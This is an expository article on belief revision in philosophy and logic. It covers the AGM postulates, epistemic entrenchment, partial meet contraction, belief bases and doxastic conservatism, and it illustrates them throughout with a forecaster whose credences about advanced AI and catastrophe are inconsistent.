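# Epistemic entrenchment and minimal change as rules for choosing which belief to give up

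## The choice that an inconsistency forces

Epistemic entrenchment and minimal change are two rules for deciding which belief to give up when a person's beliefs are inconsistent. They come from belief revision, a field in which philosophers, logicians and computer scientists study how a rational person (or a well-run database) should change a set of accepted statements. Minimal change requires a revision to disturb existing beliefs as little as possible. Under entrenchment, a person who has to give up a belief should give up the one they hold least firmly. Philosophers first developed both rules for beliefs that are either held or not, and have since looked for counterparts that apply to probabilities.

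Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence*, describes believing something as regarding it as true. A set of beliefs is consistent if they could all be true together. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, gives an example of inconsistency. A database contains four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but somebody looks into the trap and sees that it is black.

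If the observation stands, we must give up at least one of the four statements. Giving up any one is enough, because the other three are compatible with a black bird. The bird might not be a swan, for example, or it might be a swan from Australia. Logic gives no reason to give up one statement rather than another, since the false conclusion follows only from all four together.

Leaving the database inconsistent would be a poor choice, since in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. Emptying it would restore consistency but discard a lot of information that had nothing wrong with it. Even after choosing a statement to give up, as Gärdenfors points out, we still have to decide which of its weaker consequences to keep. If we give up the statement that all European swans are white, for example, we could still keep the belief that all of them except the one in the trap are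 white, or that all of them except some of the Swedish ones are white, since both are compatible with the black bird.

The same difficulty was familiar from physics. In a passage quoted in *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975), the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem held that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, only a group of hypotheses. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns from the experiment that at least one of them needs changing, but not which one.

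### Credences and coherence

Most opinions about an uncertain future are credences rather than plain beliefs. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jackson's example is that she believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but her credence is about 0.9999 in the first and only about 0.9 in the second.

The counterpart of consistency for credences is coherence, which requires that they together obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out these laws for a simple case, a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. The credences in these possibilities must not be negative and must sum to 1, and the credence in any broader claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. A weaker version of the requirement lets a person have no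 opinion about some claims, as long as the gaps could be filled with credences without breaking these laws.

One more notion is necessary. A conditional credence is the credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true; P(C|A) stands for the credence in C supposing A. The usual formula for it is

P(C|A) = P(A and C) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

The best-known argument that incoherence is a fault is about betting. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its negation. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so she loses $5 whatever happens. Some philosophers distrust the step from confidence to betting, since a person may hate to gamble. They appeal to accuracy instead, arguing that for any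 incoherent set of credences there is another set that would be closer to the truth however things turned out. Both arguments show that nobody should hold 0.75 and 0.30 together, but neither shows which of the two was too high.

### The forecaster's three numbers

The example that runs through everything below has a forecaster, two claims and three numbers.

A: someone builds, this century, AI that outperforms people at nearly all work.

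C: such AI, once built, causes a catastrophe.

C cannot be true unless A is, so C implies A, and "A and C" amounts to the same thing as C alone. The formula for conditional credence then simplifies to P(C|A) = P(C) / P(A), or, multiplied out,

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A).

The forecaster states P(A) = 0.6, P(C|A) = 0.3 and P(C) = 0.06. Each number is unobjectionable on its own. But the first two imply that P(C) is at least 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, three times the figure she gave, and adding more credences can't make the three consistent.

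The betting argument works here too, but it takes three bets. By her own probabilities, the forecaster should pay $18 for a bet that returns $30 if A is true, $94 for one that returns $100 if C is false, and $30 for one that returns $100 if C is true, with her $30 refunded if A is false. The three bets cost her $142. If nobody builds such AI, she collects nothing on the first bet, $100 on the second and her $30 refund on the third. If somebody builds it and all goes well, she collects $30 on the first and $100 on the second. If it causes a catastrophe, she collects $30 on the first and $100 on the third. She receives $130 in every case, so she always loses $12. Each price was fair by the probability it was based on, so no single bet explains the certain loss.

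She can restore coherence by changing a single number in any of three ways. For each, the table gives the resulting credences and how they divide her confidence among the three possible outcomes.

| Repair | P(A) | C given A | P(C) | No such AI | Such AI, no catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise P(C) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Lower the conditional credence | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
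| Lower P(A) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

These are very different views of AI risk. On the first, the forecaster discovers that she is much more worried than she had supposed, because her arguments about what is likely to be built and how dangerous it would be imply a nearly one in five chance of catastrophe. On the second, such AI will probably arrive but will very probably not cause a catastrophe. On the third, it is as dangerous as she first thought, but there is a four in five chance that it never arrives.

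The second and third views both put P(C) at 0.06, so a survey that collected only P(C) would count them as the same opinion. Their values of P(C) diverge if the forecaster learns only that someone has built AI of this kind. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for such cases, her new credence in C should equal her old credence in C given A, which is 0.10 on the second view and 0.30 on the third. The views also differ on how much a given precaution is worth to a world that already has the technology. A precaution that halved the danger would remove 5 percentage points of risk on the second view and 15 on the third.

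The laws of probability sometimes rule out a repair. If the forecaster had set P(C) at 0.4, changing P(A) alone could not have made her numbers consistent, because P(A) would have had to rise to 1.33. With the numbers she gave, she can make any of the three single repairs, or any of infinitely many others that change two or three numbers at once.

### The same case in plain beliefs

The structure is easier to see without numbers. Suppose the forecaster believes outright "A", "if A then C", and "not C". Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but they cannot all be true, because the first two imply C.

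Each belief excludes exactly one of the three outcomes in the table. "A" excludes the future without such AI, "if A then C" excludes the future in which such AI does no catastrophic harm, and "not C" excludes the catastrophe. Together, the three beliefs exclude every outcome. Giving up one belief makes the outcome it excluded the only possible one. A forecaster who drops "not C" must therefore expect a catastrophe, one who drops "if A then C" must expect harmless AI, and one who drops "A" must expect that nobody builds it. These changes correspond to raising P(C), lowering P(C|A) and lowering P(A), respectively.

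This is a fairly severe simplification of the numerical case. A person with a credence of 0.3 in C given A does not believe "if A then C" in any ordinary sense. A credence can also change slightly, whereas a belief in this model is either in the set or out of it.

Beliefs also cannot be derived from credences by rounding. A popular proposal is that a person believes whatever she gives a credence above some threshold. Jackson sets out the standard difficulty, the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing. With any threshold below 0.99, a person believes that each ticket will lose while knowing that one will win, so her beliefs are inconsistent even though her credences are coherent.

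The forecaster's three beliefs can work like beliefs about a lottery with three tickets. If she gave each of the three outcomes a credence of one third, she would have a credence of two thirds in "A", in "if A then C" (read as the bare denial that A is true and C false) and in "not C". With a threshold of 0.65, she would then believe all three, even though her credences are coherent. Inconsistent beliefs therefore do not prove that the credences behind them are incoherent, and a conclusion about one version of the example may not hold for the other.

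### Quine's picture

Both rules have a precursor in the closing section of *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine rejected the idea that each statement has its own set of possible experiences that would confirm or refute it. He instead described all of a person's knowledge, from geography to logic, as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, something inside has to be adjusted, but there is "much latitude of choice" about what. A person can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, for instance by dismissing the experience as a hallucination. Any statement can also be given up, and Quine mentions proposals to give up a law of logic, the excluded middle, to simplify quantum mechanics. Taken to its limit, his view would even allow the forecaster to keep her three numbers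 and abandon the law she used to multiply them.

In practice, people do not use all this freedom. Quine imagines an experience that clashes with the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. One would give up that belief, even though one could accommodate the experience by rewriting physics. Quine attributes this to a "natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible", which operates alongside a preference for simplicity. Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, summarizes this view as three demands: the revised system should square with experience, be simple, and depart from the old system as little as possible.

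The last of these is the rule of minimal change. Entrenchment appears too, in Quine's contrast between statements near the edge of the fabric, which people readily revise, and theoretical statements near its centre, which they seldom revise. The picture remained a metaphor, as Rott remarks, and Quine never meant to make a formal theory of it. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson provided one in work published in 1985, which still forms the core of the field according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

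In Quine's cases, a recalcitrant experience comes from outside, and people ordinarily accept it and revise their older beliefs. The forecaster has only done a multiplication and has observed nothing new, so none of her three numbers has the standing of fresh evidence. The first of Rott's three demands is also of little use to her, because there has been little experience yet against which to test claims about the rest of the century.

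That leaves disturbance, which can be measured in more than one way. By subtraction, raising P(C) is the smallest of the three repairs, because it changes a number by 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the conditional credence and 0.40 for P(A). By proportion, the three tie exactly, because each multiplies or divides one number by three. "As little as possible" therefore has no definite meaning here until someone chooses a measure, and that choice can settle which repair to make.

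The entrenchment rule requires the forecaster to rank her three numbers by firmness, and she can't get that ranking from the numbers themselves. Quine explains a statement's distance from the edge as nothing more than how likely we are, in practice, to choose to revise it rather than another. Rott reports a similar understanding in the later literature, where one belief is more entrenched than another if the person would keep the first and drop the second on learning that they cannot both be true. Taken as advice, this comes close to telling the forecaster to revise whichever number she was going to revise anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of entrenchment gives a more independent basis for the ranking. It appeals to a belief's explanatory power and its usefulness in inquiry, so laws of nature should in general outlast single facts. Even in the swan example, this decides little until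 one knows whether "all European swans are white" is a law or only a summary of the swans that people have happened to see.

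## The AGM theory and epistemic entrenchment, 1985 to 1988

Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, and Peter Gärdenfors had been working on conditional sentences, before the three began working together on a formal theory of belief change. Gärdenfors had drawn up general postulates for removing a sentence from a theory. Alchourrón and Makinson had examined one way of doing this, which keeps as much of the theory as possible. In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), the three described a broader family of methods and proved that these methods are exactly the ones that satisfy Gärdenfors's postulates. The result became known as the AGM theory, after their initials.

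AGM theory represents a person's beliefs as a belief set, a set of accepted sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. Such a set is infinite, so nobody has all of it in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief revision, the philosopher Isaac Levi took the set to contain everything a person is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out.

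The theory has three operations. Expansion adds a sentence, along with whatever now follows, and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence without adding any. Revision adds a sentence and removes enough old ones to keep the whole consistent. Levi proposed building revision out of the other two. To revise by "not C", one first contracts by C and then expands by "not C". Any choice about what to give up is therefore made during the contraction.

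Revision in this theory starts from consistent beliefs, so suppose the forecaster begins with only two of her three: "A" (somebody builds AI this century that outperforms people at nearly all work) and "if A then C" (such AI causes a catastrophe). She concludes C. Then she learns "not C", perhaps from a source she trusts.

### Contraction step by step

The forecaster has to contract by C. This means giving up C and at least one of "A" and "if A then C", because those two together imply C.

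The first step is to find the remainders. A remainder is a subset of the belief set that is as large as it can be without implying C, so adding back any missing belief would make it imply C. There is usually more than one. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, illustrates this with a person who believes two unrelated claims and has to give up their conjunction. Dropping either claim is enough, and neither of the resulting sets contains the other.

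Remainders also differ on matters unrelated to the conflict. Suppose the forecaster has no opinion on whether it will rain in Paris on New Year's Day 2050. Her belief set still contains "C or it rains" and "C or it stays dry", because both follow from C. Together they imply C, since the day must be either wet or dry. Each remainder therefore contains exactly one of them, because it must be as large as possible without implying C. If her language covers only A, C and the weather in Paris, she has four remainders.

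| Remainder | Main belief it keeps | Weather sentence it keeps | What she believes after adding "not C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C or it rains | Such AI without catastrophe; rain |
| 2 | A | C or it stays dry | Such AI without catastrophe; dry |
| 3 | If A then C | C or it rains | No such AI; rain |
| 4 | If A then C | C or it stays dry | No such AI; dry |

The most literal way to minimize loss, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls maxichoice contraction, is to keep a single remainder and discard the others. The last column of the table shows the problem: whichever remainder the forecaster keeps, she ends up with a firm opinion about the weather in Paris, although she has learned nothing about it. The same argument applies to any other sentence in her language, so a person who revised her beliefs this way would have an opinion on every question she could formulate after her first conflict.

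The opposite policy, which the encyclopedia calls full meet contraction, is to keep only the sentences common to all the remainders. This removes the invented weather forecast, but also "A" and "if A then C", since neither is in all four sets. The forecaster loses unrelated beliefs too. Suppose she also believes that Paris is in France. Since "C or Paris is not in France" follows from C, some remainder contains that sentence but not the belief about France, so she loses that belief. After adding "not C", she believes only "not C" and its logical consequences.

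Partial meet contraction, the main innovation of 1985, lies between the two. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the person keeps the beliefs common to all of them. If the forecaster thinks it more important to keep "A", she selects the first and second remainders, which both contain it. The two differ about the rain, so she still has no opinion about that. Once she adds "not C", she expects such AI to arrive without a catastrophe. If she selects the third and fourth remainders instead, she keeps the conditional and concludes that nobody will build such AI.

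The construction avoids both absurd results, but it relies on a selection function that already settles the choice the forecaster wanted help with. The definition requires only that the function select at least one remainder whenever there are any. In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies report a common conviction that logic does not determine which remainders to prefer.

### The six postulates and the dispute over Recovery

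The central theorem of the 1985 paper characterizes partial meet contraction without mentioning remainders. An operation that removes a sentence p from a belief set is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies six postulates:

- Closure: the result is again a belief set, containing all its own logical consequences.
- Success: the result does not contain p, unless p is a logical truth.
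- Inclusion: the result contains nothing that the person did not believe before.
- Vacuity: if she did not believe p in the first place, nothing changes.
- Extensionality: contracting by logically equivalent sentences gives the same result.
- Recovery: adding p to the result brings back every belief that she lost.

Critics have questioned several of these postulates. Success fails for a person who refuses to withdraw certain beliefs even though they are not logical truths. Inclusion is doubtful because people usually give up a belief when they learn something new, and the new information should presumably be among the resulting beliefs. Recovery, the postulate that enforces minimal change, has caused the most argument. Without it, a person could satisfy the other five by giving up everything except the logical truths whenever she had to give up any belief.

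Recovery holds for every partial meet contraction because the contraction keeps certain conditionals. Suppose a person gives up p and also loses another belief, q. Her belief set contained "if p then q", since that follows from q. Any set of sentences that implies p together with this conditional also implies p without it, so every remainder keeps the conditional. When she adds p again, q follows from p and the conditional.

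Recovery sometimes gives the result one would want. A person who loses her belief that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then regains it, seems to return to where she was. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells him that the book is a historical novel, so he stops believing that Cleopatra had a child at all. He then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. By Recovery, he must now believe again that she had a son and a daughter, though his only grounds for either belief came from the novel. The beliefs return because he has kept the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had both a son and a daughter", which he had no reason to keep once he knew the book was a novel.

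In a more extreme companion example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and hence a criminal, and then gives up both beliefs. If he later learns that George is a shoplifter, he must conclude that George is a criminal and, by Recovery, a mass murderer.

These cases count heavily against Recovery as a general rule, because the person's evidence for the lost belief has gone and nothing has replaced it. But a better rule has been hard to find. One candidate, core-retainment, lets a person drop a belief only if it contributes in some way to her commitment to p. Any contraction of a belief set that satisfies core-retainment also satisfies Recovery, even though core-retainment looks weaker. According to the encyclopedia's July 2026 revision, finding a plausible contraction for belief sets that avoids Recovery is still an open problem.

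The dispute matters less to someone who, like the forecaster, contracts only as a step in revision. Pollock and Gillies state a theorem that the six basic postulates for revision follow from the contraction postulates other than Recovery. The forecaster is going to add "not C", so the disputed conditionals, which begin "if C", will not affect the result.

### Ranking single beliefs

Selecting among remainders means comparing very large sets of sentences. In a 1988 book and a paper with Makinson the same year, Gärdenfors proposed ranking individual sentences instead. This ranking, called epistemic entrenchment, must satisfy five postulates.

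Transitivity requires that if p ranks no higher than q, and q no higher than r, then p ranks no higher than r. Dominance requires that if p implies q, then p ranks no higher than q. Doyle explains that a person who gives up q must also give up p, but may be able to give up p and keep q, so giving up p is the smaller change.

Conjunctiveness requires "p and q" to rank at least as high as one of its two parts. A person who gives up the conjunction must give up p or q, so she can't be more willing to give up the conjunction than the part she holds less firmly. Dominance prevents the conjunction from ranking above either part, because it implies both. It therefore ranks level with the lower of the two.

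The other two postulates fix the ends of the scale. If a person's beliefs are consistent, minimality puts all the sentences she does not believe, and only those, at the bottom. Maximality allows only logical truths at the top.

Entrenchment differs from probability. If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, their conjunction has a probability of 0.81, but in an entrenchment ranking the conjunction would be as firm as the claims themselves. Lindström and Rabinowicz (1991), in *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision*, compare the two kinds of representation and warn that they obey different axioms. The forecaster therefore cannot obtain an entrenchment ranking by ordering her beliefs by credence.

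Given a ranking, the rule for contraction is that a person who gives up p keeps another belief q if and only if p ranks strictly below "p or q". (If p is a logical truth, she keeps everything.) The disjunction is equivalent to "if not p, then q", so she keeps q when she holds that conditional more firmly than p itself.

Doyle reports an example from Gärdenfors that illustrates the rule. Somebody believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and therefore that Oscar is wearing his hat. She then gives up the belief that it is raining. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat, "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat" ranks above "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat", and she also gives up the belief that he is wearing it. If Oscar wears his hat whatever the weather, the ranking is reversed and she keeps that belief. The belief set is the same in both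 cases, so the ranking alone determines whether she keeps the belief about the hat.

A simpler rule would keep q whenever p ranks below q itself. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied this rule under the name of severe withdrawal. It avoids Recovery, but it creates connections between unrelated beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. If one belief ranks higher, the simpler rule doesn't let her give it up without losing the other as well. If they rank equally, she loses both by giving up either.

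The theorem that connects the two halves of AGM theory is that the "p or q" rule produces exactly the partial meet contractions with an orderly selection function. Such a function always picks the best remainders according to some transitive relation. The orderly contractions are also exactly those that satisfy the basic six postulates and two more about conjunctions. The first is that anything that would survive giving up p, and would also survive giving up q, must survive giving up "p and q". The second is that if giving up "p and q" makes a person lose her belief in p, she must lose everything that she would have lost by giving up p alone.

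Within this theory, minimal change and entrenchment are therefore two ways of describing the same operations, although Rott later disputed whether either description is accurate. The theorem lets the forecaster rank sentences instead of choosing among remainders, and she can now work out which beliefs she would give up under each ranking.

### What the ranking decides for the forecaster

She believes "A" and "if A then C", and has learned "not C". C is equivalent to the conjunction of "A or C" and "if A then C". If A is true, C follows from the conditional, and if A is false, it follows from the disjunction. A conjunction has the same rank as its lower-ranked part, so C has the same rank as the lower-ranked of these two sentences.

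Under the rule, she keeps "A" if C ranks below "A or C". She keeps the conditional if C ranks below "C or (if A then C)", which is equivalent to the conditional because C implies it. Suppose "A or C" ranks higher than the conditional. Then C ranks level with the conditional and below "A or C", so she keeps "A" and gives up the conditional. When she adds "not C", she expects such AI to arrive without causing a catastrophe.

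If the two ranks are swapped, C is level with "A or C", so she gives up "A" and keeps the conditional. She then adds "not C" and concludes that nobody will build such AI this century. If the two sentences rank equally, she gives up both beliefs and is left with only "not C".

In her case, C cannot be true unless A is, so "A or C" has the same content as "A", and the decision depends on whether she holds "A" or the conditional more firmly. Both of the following rankings, in which a higher number means a firmer belief, satisfy all five postulates.

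| | A held more firmly | Conditional held more firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of "A" | 2 | 1 |
| Rank of "if A then C" | 1 | 2 |
| Rank of C | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of "not C" before she learns it | 0 | 0 |
| Belief she gives up along with C | If A then C | A |
| Conclusion | Such AI arrives without catastrophe | Nobody builds such AI |

The postulates exclude some rankings, such as any that places C above A, but they don't constrain the one comparison that matters here.

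Transitivity, Dominance and Conjunctiveness together imply that, of any two sentences, either one ranks higher or they are level. Lindström and Rabinowicz drop this requirement and let some beliefs be incomparable. A forecaster may be unable to say whether a prediction about technology is firmer than a claim about its dangers, which is different from judging them equal. On their account, she may reasonably keep either belief and give up the other. Under the original theory, she would have to give up both if they were tied. Their version describes her situation more accurately, but it openly allows two answers.

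### Where the ranking comes from

The forecaster could try to rank her beliefs by their explanatory power and overall informational value, as Gärdenfors originally intended. "If A then C" might follow from a general account of how very capable systems behave, and so explain a good deal, while "A" predicts a single event. In that case she should keep the conditional and conclude that nobody will build such AI. But "A" might equally follow from a general account of how technology progresses, and the conditional might be based on a few stories about accidents. To compare their explanatory power, she would first have to decide how good those accounts are, which is most of what people disagree about.

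The postulates also prevent a ranking from simply following explanatory power. A law implies each of its instances, so by Dominance it can never rank above any of them. "All European swans are white" ranks no higher than "if the bird in the trap is a European swan, it is white", although the law explains far more. Explanatory power can still help with some comparisons, because a law can outrank an independent fact, such as that the bird is a swan.

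Doyle lists other properties that might make a belief more entrenched: being more specific, more recently adopted, held for longer, more probable, or from a higher authority. Recency and long standing conflict. Several of the criteria also leave some beliefs unranked relative to each other, since authorities don't cover everything and two beliefs can each be more specific than the other in some respect. A complete ranking would have to fill these gaps and settle the conflicts, which means ranking the criteria too. More than three decades later, Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, still find that the theory gives limited guidance on how to obtain such a ranking from users, data or experts.

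Quine's alternative is to derive the ranking from the person's own dispositions or, as Lindström and Rabinowicz put it, from her determination to keep each belief in the face of new information. The formal version is based on what she would give up if she had to give up "p and q". If she would give up p, then p ranks no higher than q. Logical truths need a separate clause, since she can never give them up. This method always produces a ranking if her contractions obey the AGM postulates, and it needs no theory of explanation.

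The definition is sound, but as advice it is as circular as Quine's version, since a forecaster who follows it gives up whichever belief she would have given up anyway. Pollock and Gillies raise a similar doubt, saying that the orderings in the literature could reflect nothing more than personal preferences.

The best reply is that a ranking has to cover many choices at once, and a person's choices may not fit any ranking. Suppose the forecaster also believes T, that inspectors can recognize dangerous AI before anyone releases it. If she learned that "A" and "if A then C" were not both true, she would give up the conditional. If she learned that the conditional and T were not both true, she would give up T. T ranks below the conditional, which ranks below "A", so by Transitivity T ranks below "A". If she learned that "A" and T were not both true, she would therefore have to give up T. If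 she would give up "A" instead, no ranking fits all three of her choices, and she needs to change at least one of them.

So the rule constrains the forecaster's choices even if the ranking comes only from her dispositions. It is rather like the requirement that preferences be transitive, which can show that a person is inconsistent without determining what she should want. But the rule can only constrain several choices taken together. The forecaster has one conflict between two beliefs, and whichever she gives up, her choice fits some acceptable ranking. Even when a set of her choices violates the postulates, the postulates do not determine which choice to change, so she still faces a version of her original problem.

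The AGM theory requires consistency only between choices made from the same state of belief. Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, illustrates this with the example of Sophia, who believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that Wednesday will be sunny, and that weather forecasts are always reliable. Her belief about Wednesday is the least entrenched of the three, and her trust in forecasts is the most entrenched. On Monday she learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days, so she gives up her belief that Wednesday will be sunny. Then Tuesday turns out to be sunny. She must now doubt either that forecasts are always reliable or that she heard this one correctly.

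Sophia cannot use her original ranking, because she made it before she had the belief about Monday's forecast. AGM revision gave her a new belief set but no new ranking. Later theories, beginning in the 1990s, added rules for updating the ranking. Under AGM theory itself, she could choose a new ranking after every revision and so favour whichever beliefs she liked each time without breaking a postulate.

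A ranking would provide independent guidance if it were based on the person's reasons for her beliefs. In an example from Pollock and Gillies, Jones comes into a windowless room and says that it is raining, and Smith says that it is not. A listener who trusts them equally should suspend judgment, while one who trusts either of them more should believe that person. What the listener should believe depends on the strength of the evidence, not on her reluctance to change her mind. Pollock and Gillies think AGM theory is mistaken from the start because it includes only a person's beliefs and the logical relations between them, and leaves out the arguments by which she came to hold them.

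Doyle had built a computer system that recorded such reasons, and he expected these records to be the most natural way to produce and update an entrenchment ranking. Gärdenfors, like the philosopher Gilbert Harman, objected that people seldom remember their reasons, and he thought keeping track of them was more work than it was worth. Doyle replied that if the ranking contains all the information in the reasons, keeping it up to date must take roughly as much work. If he is right, a ranking can summarize the forecaster's grounds for her beliefs, but she still has to go back to those grounds to maintain it.

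### Starting from an inconsistency

So far, the forecaster's beliefs have been consistent until she learned something new. But in her original predicament, she believed "A", "if A then C" and "not C" together without having learned anything new. AGM theory cannot start from inconsistent beliefs like these.

The reason is that a belief set is closed, meaning it contains everything that follows from it, so the forecaster's three contradictory beliefs generate a belief set containing every sentence in the language, including "nobody will ever build such AI" and "Paris is not in France". Someone with inconsistent beliefs about swans would have the same set, because there is only one inconsistent belief set. The set does not show which three sentences caused the contradiction.

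Belief bases preserve that information. A belief base is the set of sentences a person believes independently, without their consequences added. She also believes the consequences, but only because the base implies them, and she loses them when she gives up the sentences that support them. Different inconsistent bases remain different, so a method of repair can work on the particular sentences in each.

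Bases also avoid the worst results of Recovery. If the reader's base contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter" as separate items, then giving up "Cleopatra had a child" removes both. The conditional that brought them back under Recovery was held only because it followed from them, so it goes too. When he later learns that she had a child, he adds that belief without regaining the other two.

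In 1991 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduced consolidation, an operation that makes an inconsistent base consistent. A natural way to perform it is to contract the base by a contradiction, which means removing enough sentences that no contradiction follows. As before, this is done by finding the largest subsets that do not imply a contradiction, selecting the best of them, and keeping the sentences they all have in common.

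The forecaster's base has three largest consistent subsets, each of which leaves out one sentence. By selecting just one of them, she can make any of her three original repairs. AGM revision allowed only two, because Success requires her to keep whatever she has just learned. Consolidation doesn't protect any sentence in this way, so it suits a forecaster whose beliefs include no fresh evidence.

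Selecting a single subset is harmless this time, because "C or it rains" was never in her base and so can't leave her with an unwanted opinion about Paris. Ties still make her give up more beliefs. If she selects the two subsets that contain "A", she keeps only "A" and has no view on whether such AI causes a catastrophe. If she selects all three, they have nothing in common, and she ends up with no beliefs on the subject.

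So she still needs a preference among the subsets, and with bases she also needs to decide which sentences go on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with two people, Abe and Bob. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal to subsidize the steel industry, and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the proposal, and that Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. The same sentences follow from both bases. Then both men learn that the party will not support the proposal. Abe still believes that Ms. Smith will vote for it, but Bob now believes that she won't.

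In a theory of belief sets, the same difference would be one of ranking. Abe would give priority to the belief about Ms. Smith's vote, and Bob to the link between her vote and the party's. With bases, part of the choice depends on which beliefs are listed instead of how they are ranked. This is an advantage when the list reflects how a person acquired their beliefs, as it plausibly does for Abe and Bob.

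The forecaster's case depends on her list in the same way. Suppose she combines two of her three sentences, so that her base contains "A and not C" and "if A then C". She still asserts exactly what she did before, but the base now has only two largest consistent subsets, one for each sentence. If she keeps the conjunction, she expects such AI without a catastrophe. If she keeps the conditional, she has no opinion on whether anyone will build such AI, because she gave up "A" along with the rest of the conjunction. She can no longer end up expecting a catastrophe, which was one of her three options when the sentences were separate. A forecaster would have the shorter list if she took "A and not C" whole from one optimistic report, and the longer one if she reached the two conclusions on different grounds.

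## Harman's conservatism and its critics, 1975 to 2008

Minimal change assumes that a person's existing beliefs are worth keeping, and philosophers disagree about whether they are. Conservatism is the view that already holding a belief counts in favour of keeping it, or at least permits a person to keep it until she has a reason against it. Doyle points out that writers on belief revision also use "conservatism" to mean minimal change, which concerns how much to give up once something has to go, rather than whether to give up a belief at all. A computer system that drops every belief whose recorded reason has disappeared is not conservative in the first sense, but it can still change as few beliefs as its records allow.

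### Three theses under one name

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* distinguishes three theses. Differential conservatism, which Lawrence Sklar defended in 1975, lets a person keep a hypothesis after she learns of an incompatible one that the evidence supports equally well. Perseverance conservatism, which Gilbert Harman defended in 1986, lets her keep any belief unless she has a special reason to give it up. Generation conservatism is the claim that merely holding a belief gives it some justification. Roderick Chisholm used it to defend the theory that all justification starts from basic beliefs, which need no support from other beliefs.

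Sklar thought that people justify a belief by appealing to background beliefs that nobody is questioning at the time. Two people with incompatible bodies of belief could then both be justified, each by their own background beliefs. A person who learns of such an alternative needs a reason to keep her own beliefs, and Sklar answered that she may keep them because she already holds them.

One objection in the encyclopedia is that the background beliefs need justification too. If they get it by fitting together with everything else the person believes, then that fit provides all the justification and conservatism is redundant. If they get it simply by being held, Sklar needs generation conservatism, which he rejected as too strong. His thesis is also hard to reconcile with the idea that equally good rivals should lower a person's confidence. One rival suggests that she may have misjudged the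 evidence, and several suggest it strongly. Marc Moffett replied in 2007 that such rivals are extremely common, so a person who gave up a belief whenever she met one would have to be neutral about much of what she thinks. That may be a practical reason to keep the beliefs, but it is not obviously a reason to think they are true.

The forecaster can't use Sklar's thesis to choose a repair. It justifies keeping a hypothesis that someone already holds, and her three sentences ("A", "if A then C" and "not C") can't all be true. The thesis does apply once she has chosen. If the evidence supports all three repairs equally and she settles on harmless AI more or less at random, it allows her to keep that view, even though she knows that either of the others would have been just as good.

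### Harman's principles

Perseverance conservatism is one part of the theory of reasoning in Harman's *Change in View*, a book of 1986 reprinted in part in 2008. It is a theory for people with limited memory and time. Feldman (1989) lists its main principles in a review. People should not clutter their minds with trivialities, and should add a belief only if they are interested in whether it is true. They should try to avoid beliefs that they recognize as inconsistent. Under the Get Back Principle, they should not give up a belief that they could immediately and reasonably infer again. When another principle forces a change, they should make the smallest one, which they find by counting the explicit beliefs they add and drop. (An explicit belief is one that a person has actually stored, as opposed to one she could easily work out.)

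Harman also wants people to make their beliefs explain one another as well as possible. He calls this coherence, but it has little to do with the coherence of credences, so "explanatory coherence" is the safer name.

Harman's theory departs from AGM theory at several points. His ban on clutter excludes nearly all the consequences, such as "C or it rains", that fill an AGM belief set. He also lets people tolerate an inconsistency for a while. When they lack the time or ability to trace its source, it can be better to keep the conflicting beliefs and infer nothing from the conflict. So the forecaster may keep all three of her beliefs while she looks into them, without becoming committed to every sentence in the language.

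Doyle observes that no fixed ranking of beliefs can express the rule of changing as few as possible. Suppose that p is incompatible with q and also with r. Keeping p would mean giving up both q and r, so p should go, and a ranking would have to place p below the other two. But if instead q were incompatible with both p and r, q should go, and the ranking would have to place q below p. No ranking fixed beforehand can do both, because which belief should go depends on which beliefs conflict.

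### Weighing change against explanation

A small change may leave beliefs that explain little, and a larger one may produce a better explanation, so Harman needs some way to weigh the size of a change against how well the resulting beliefs explain things. In *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues (1987) examined whether simple counting would be enough.

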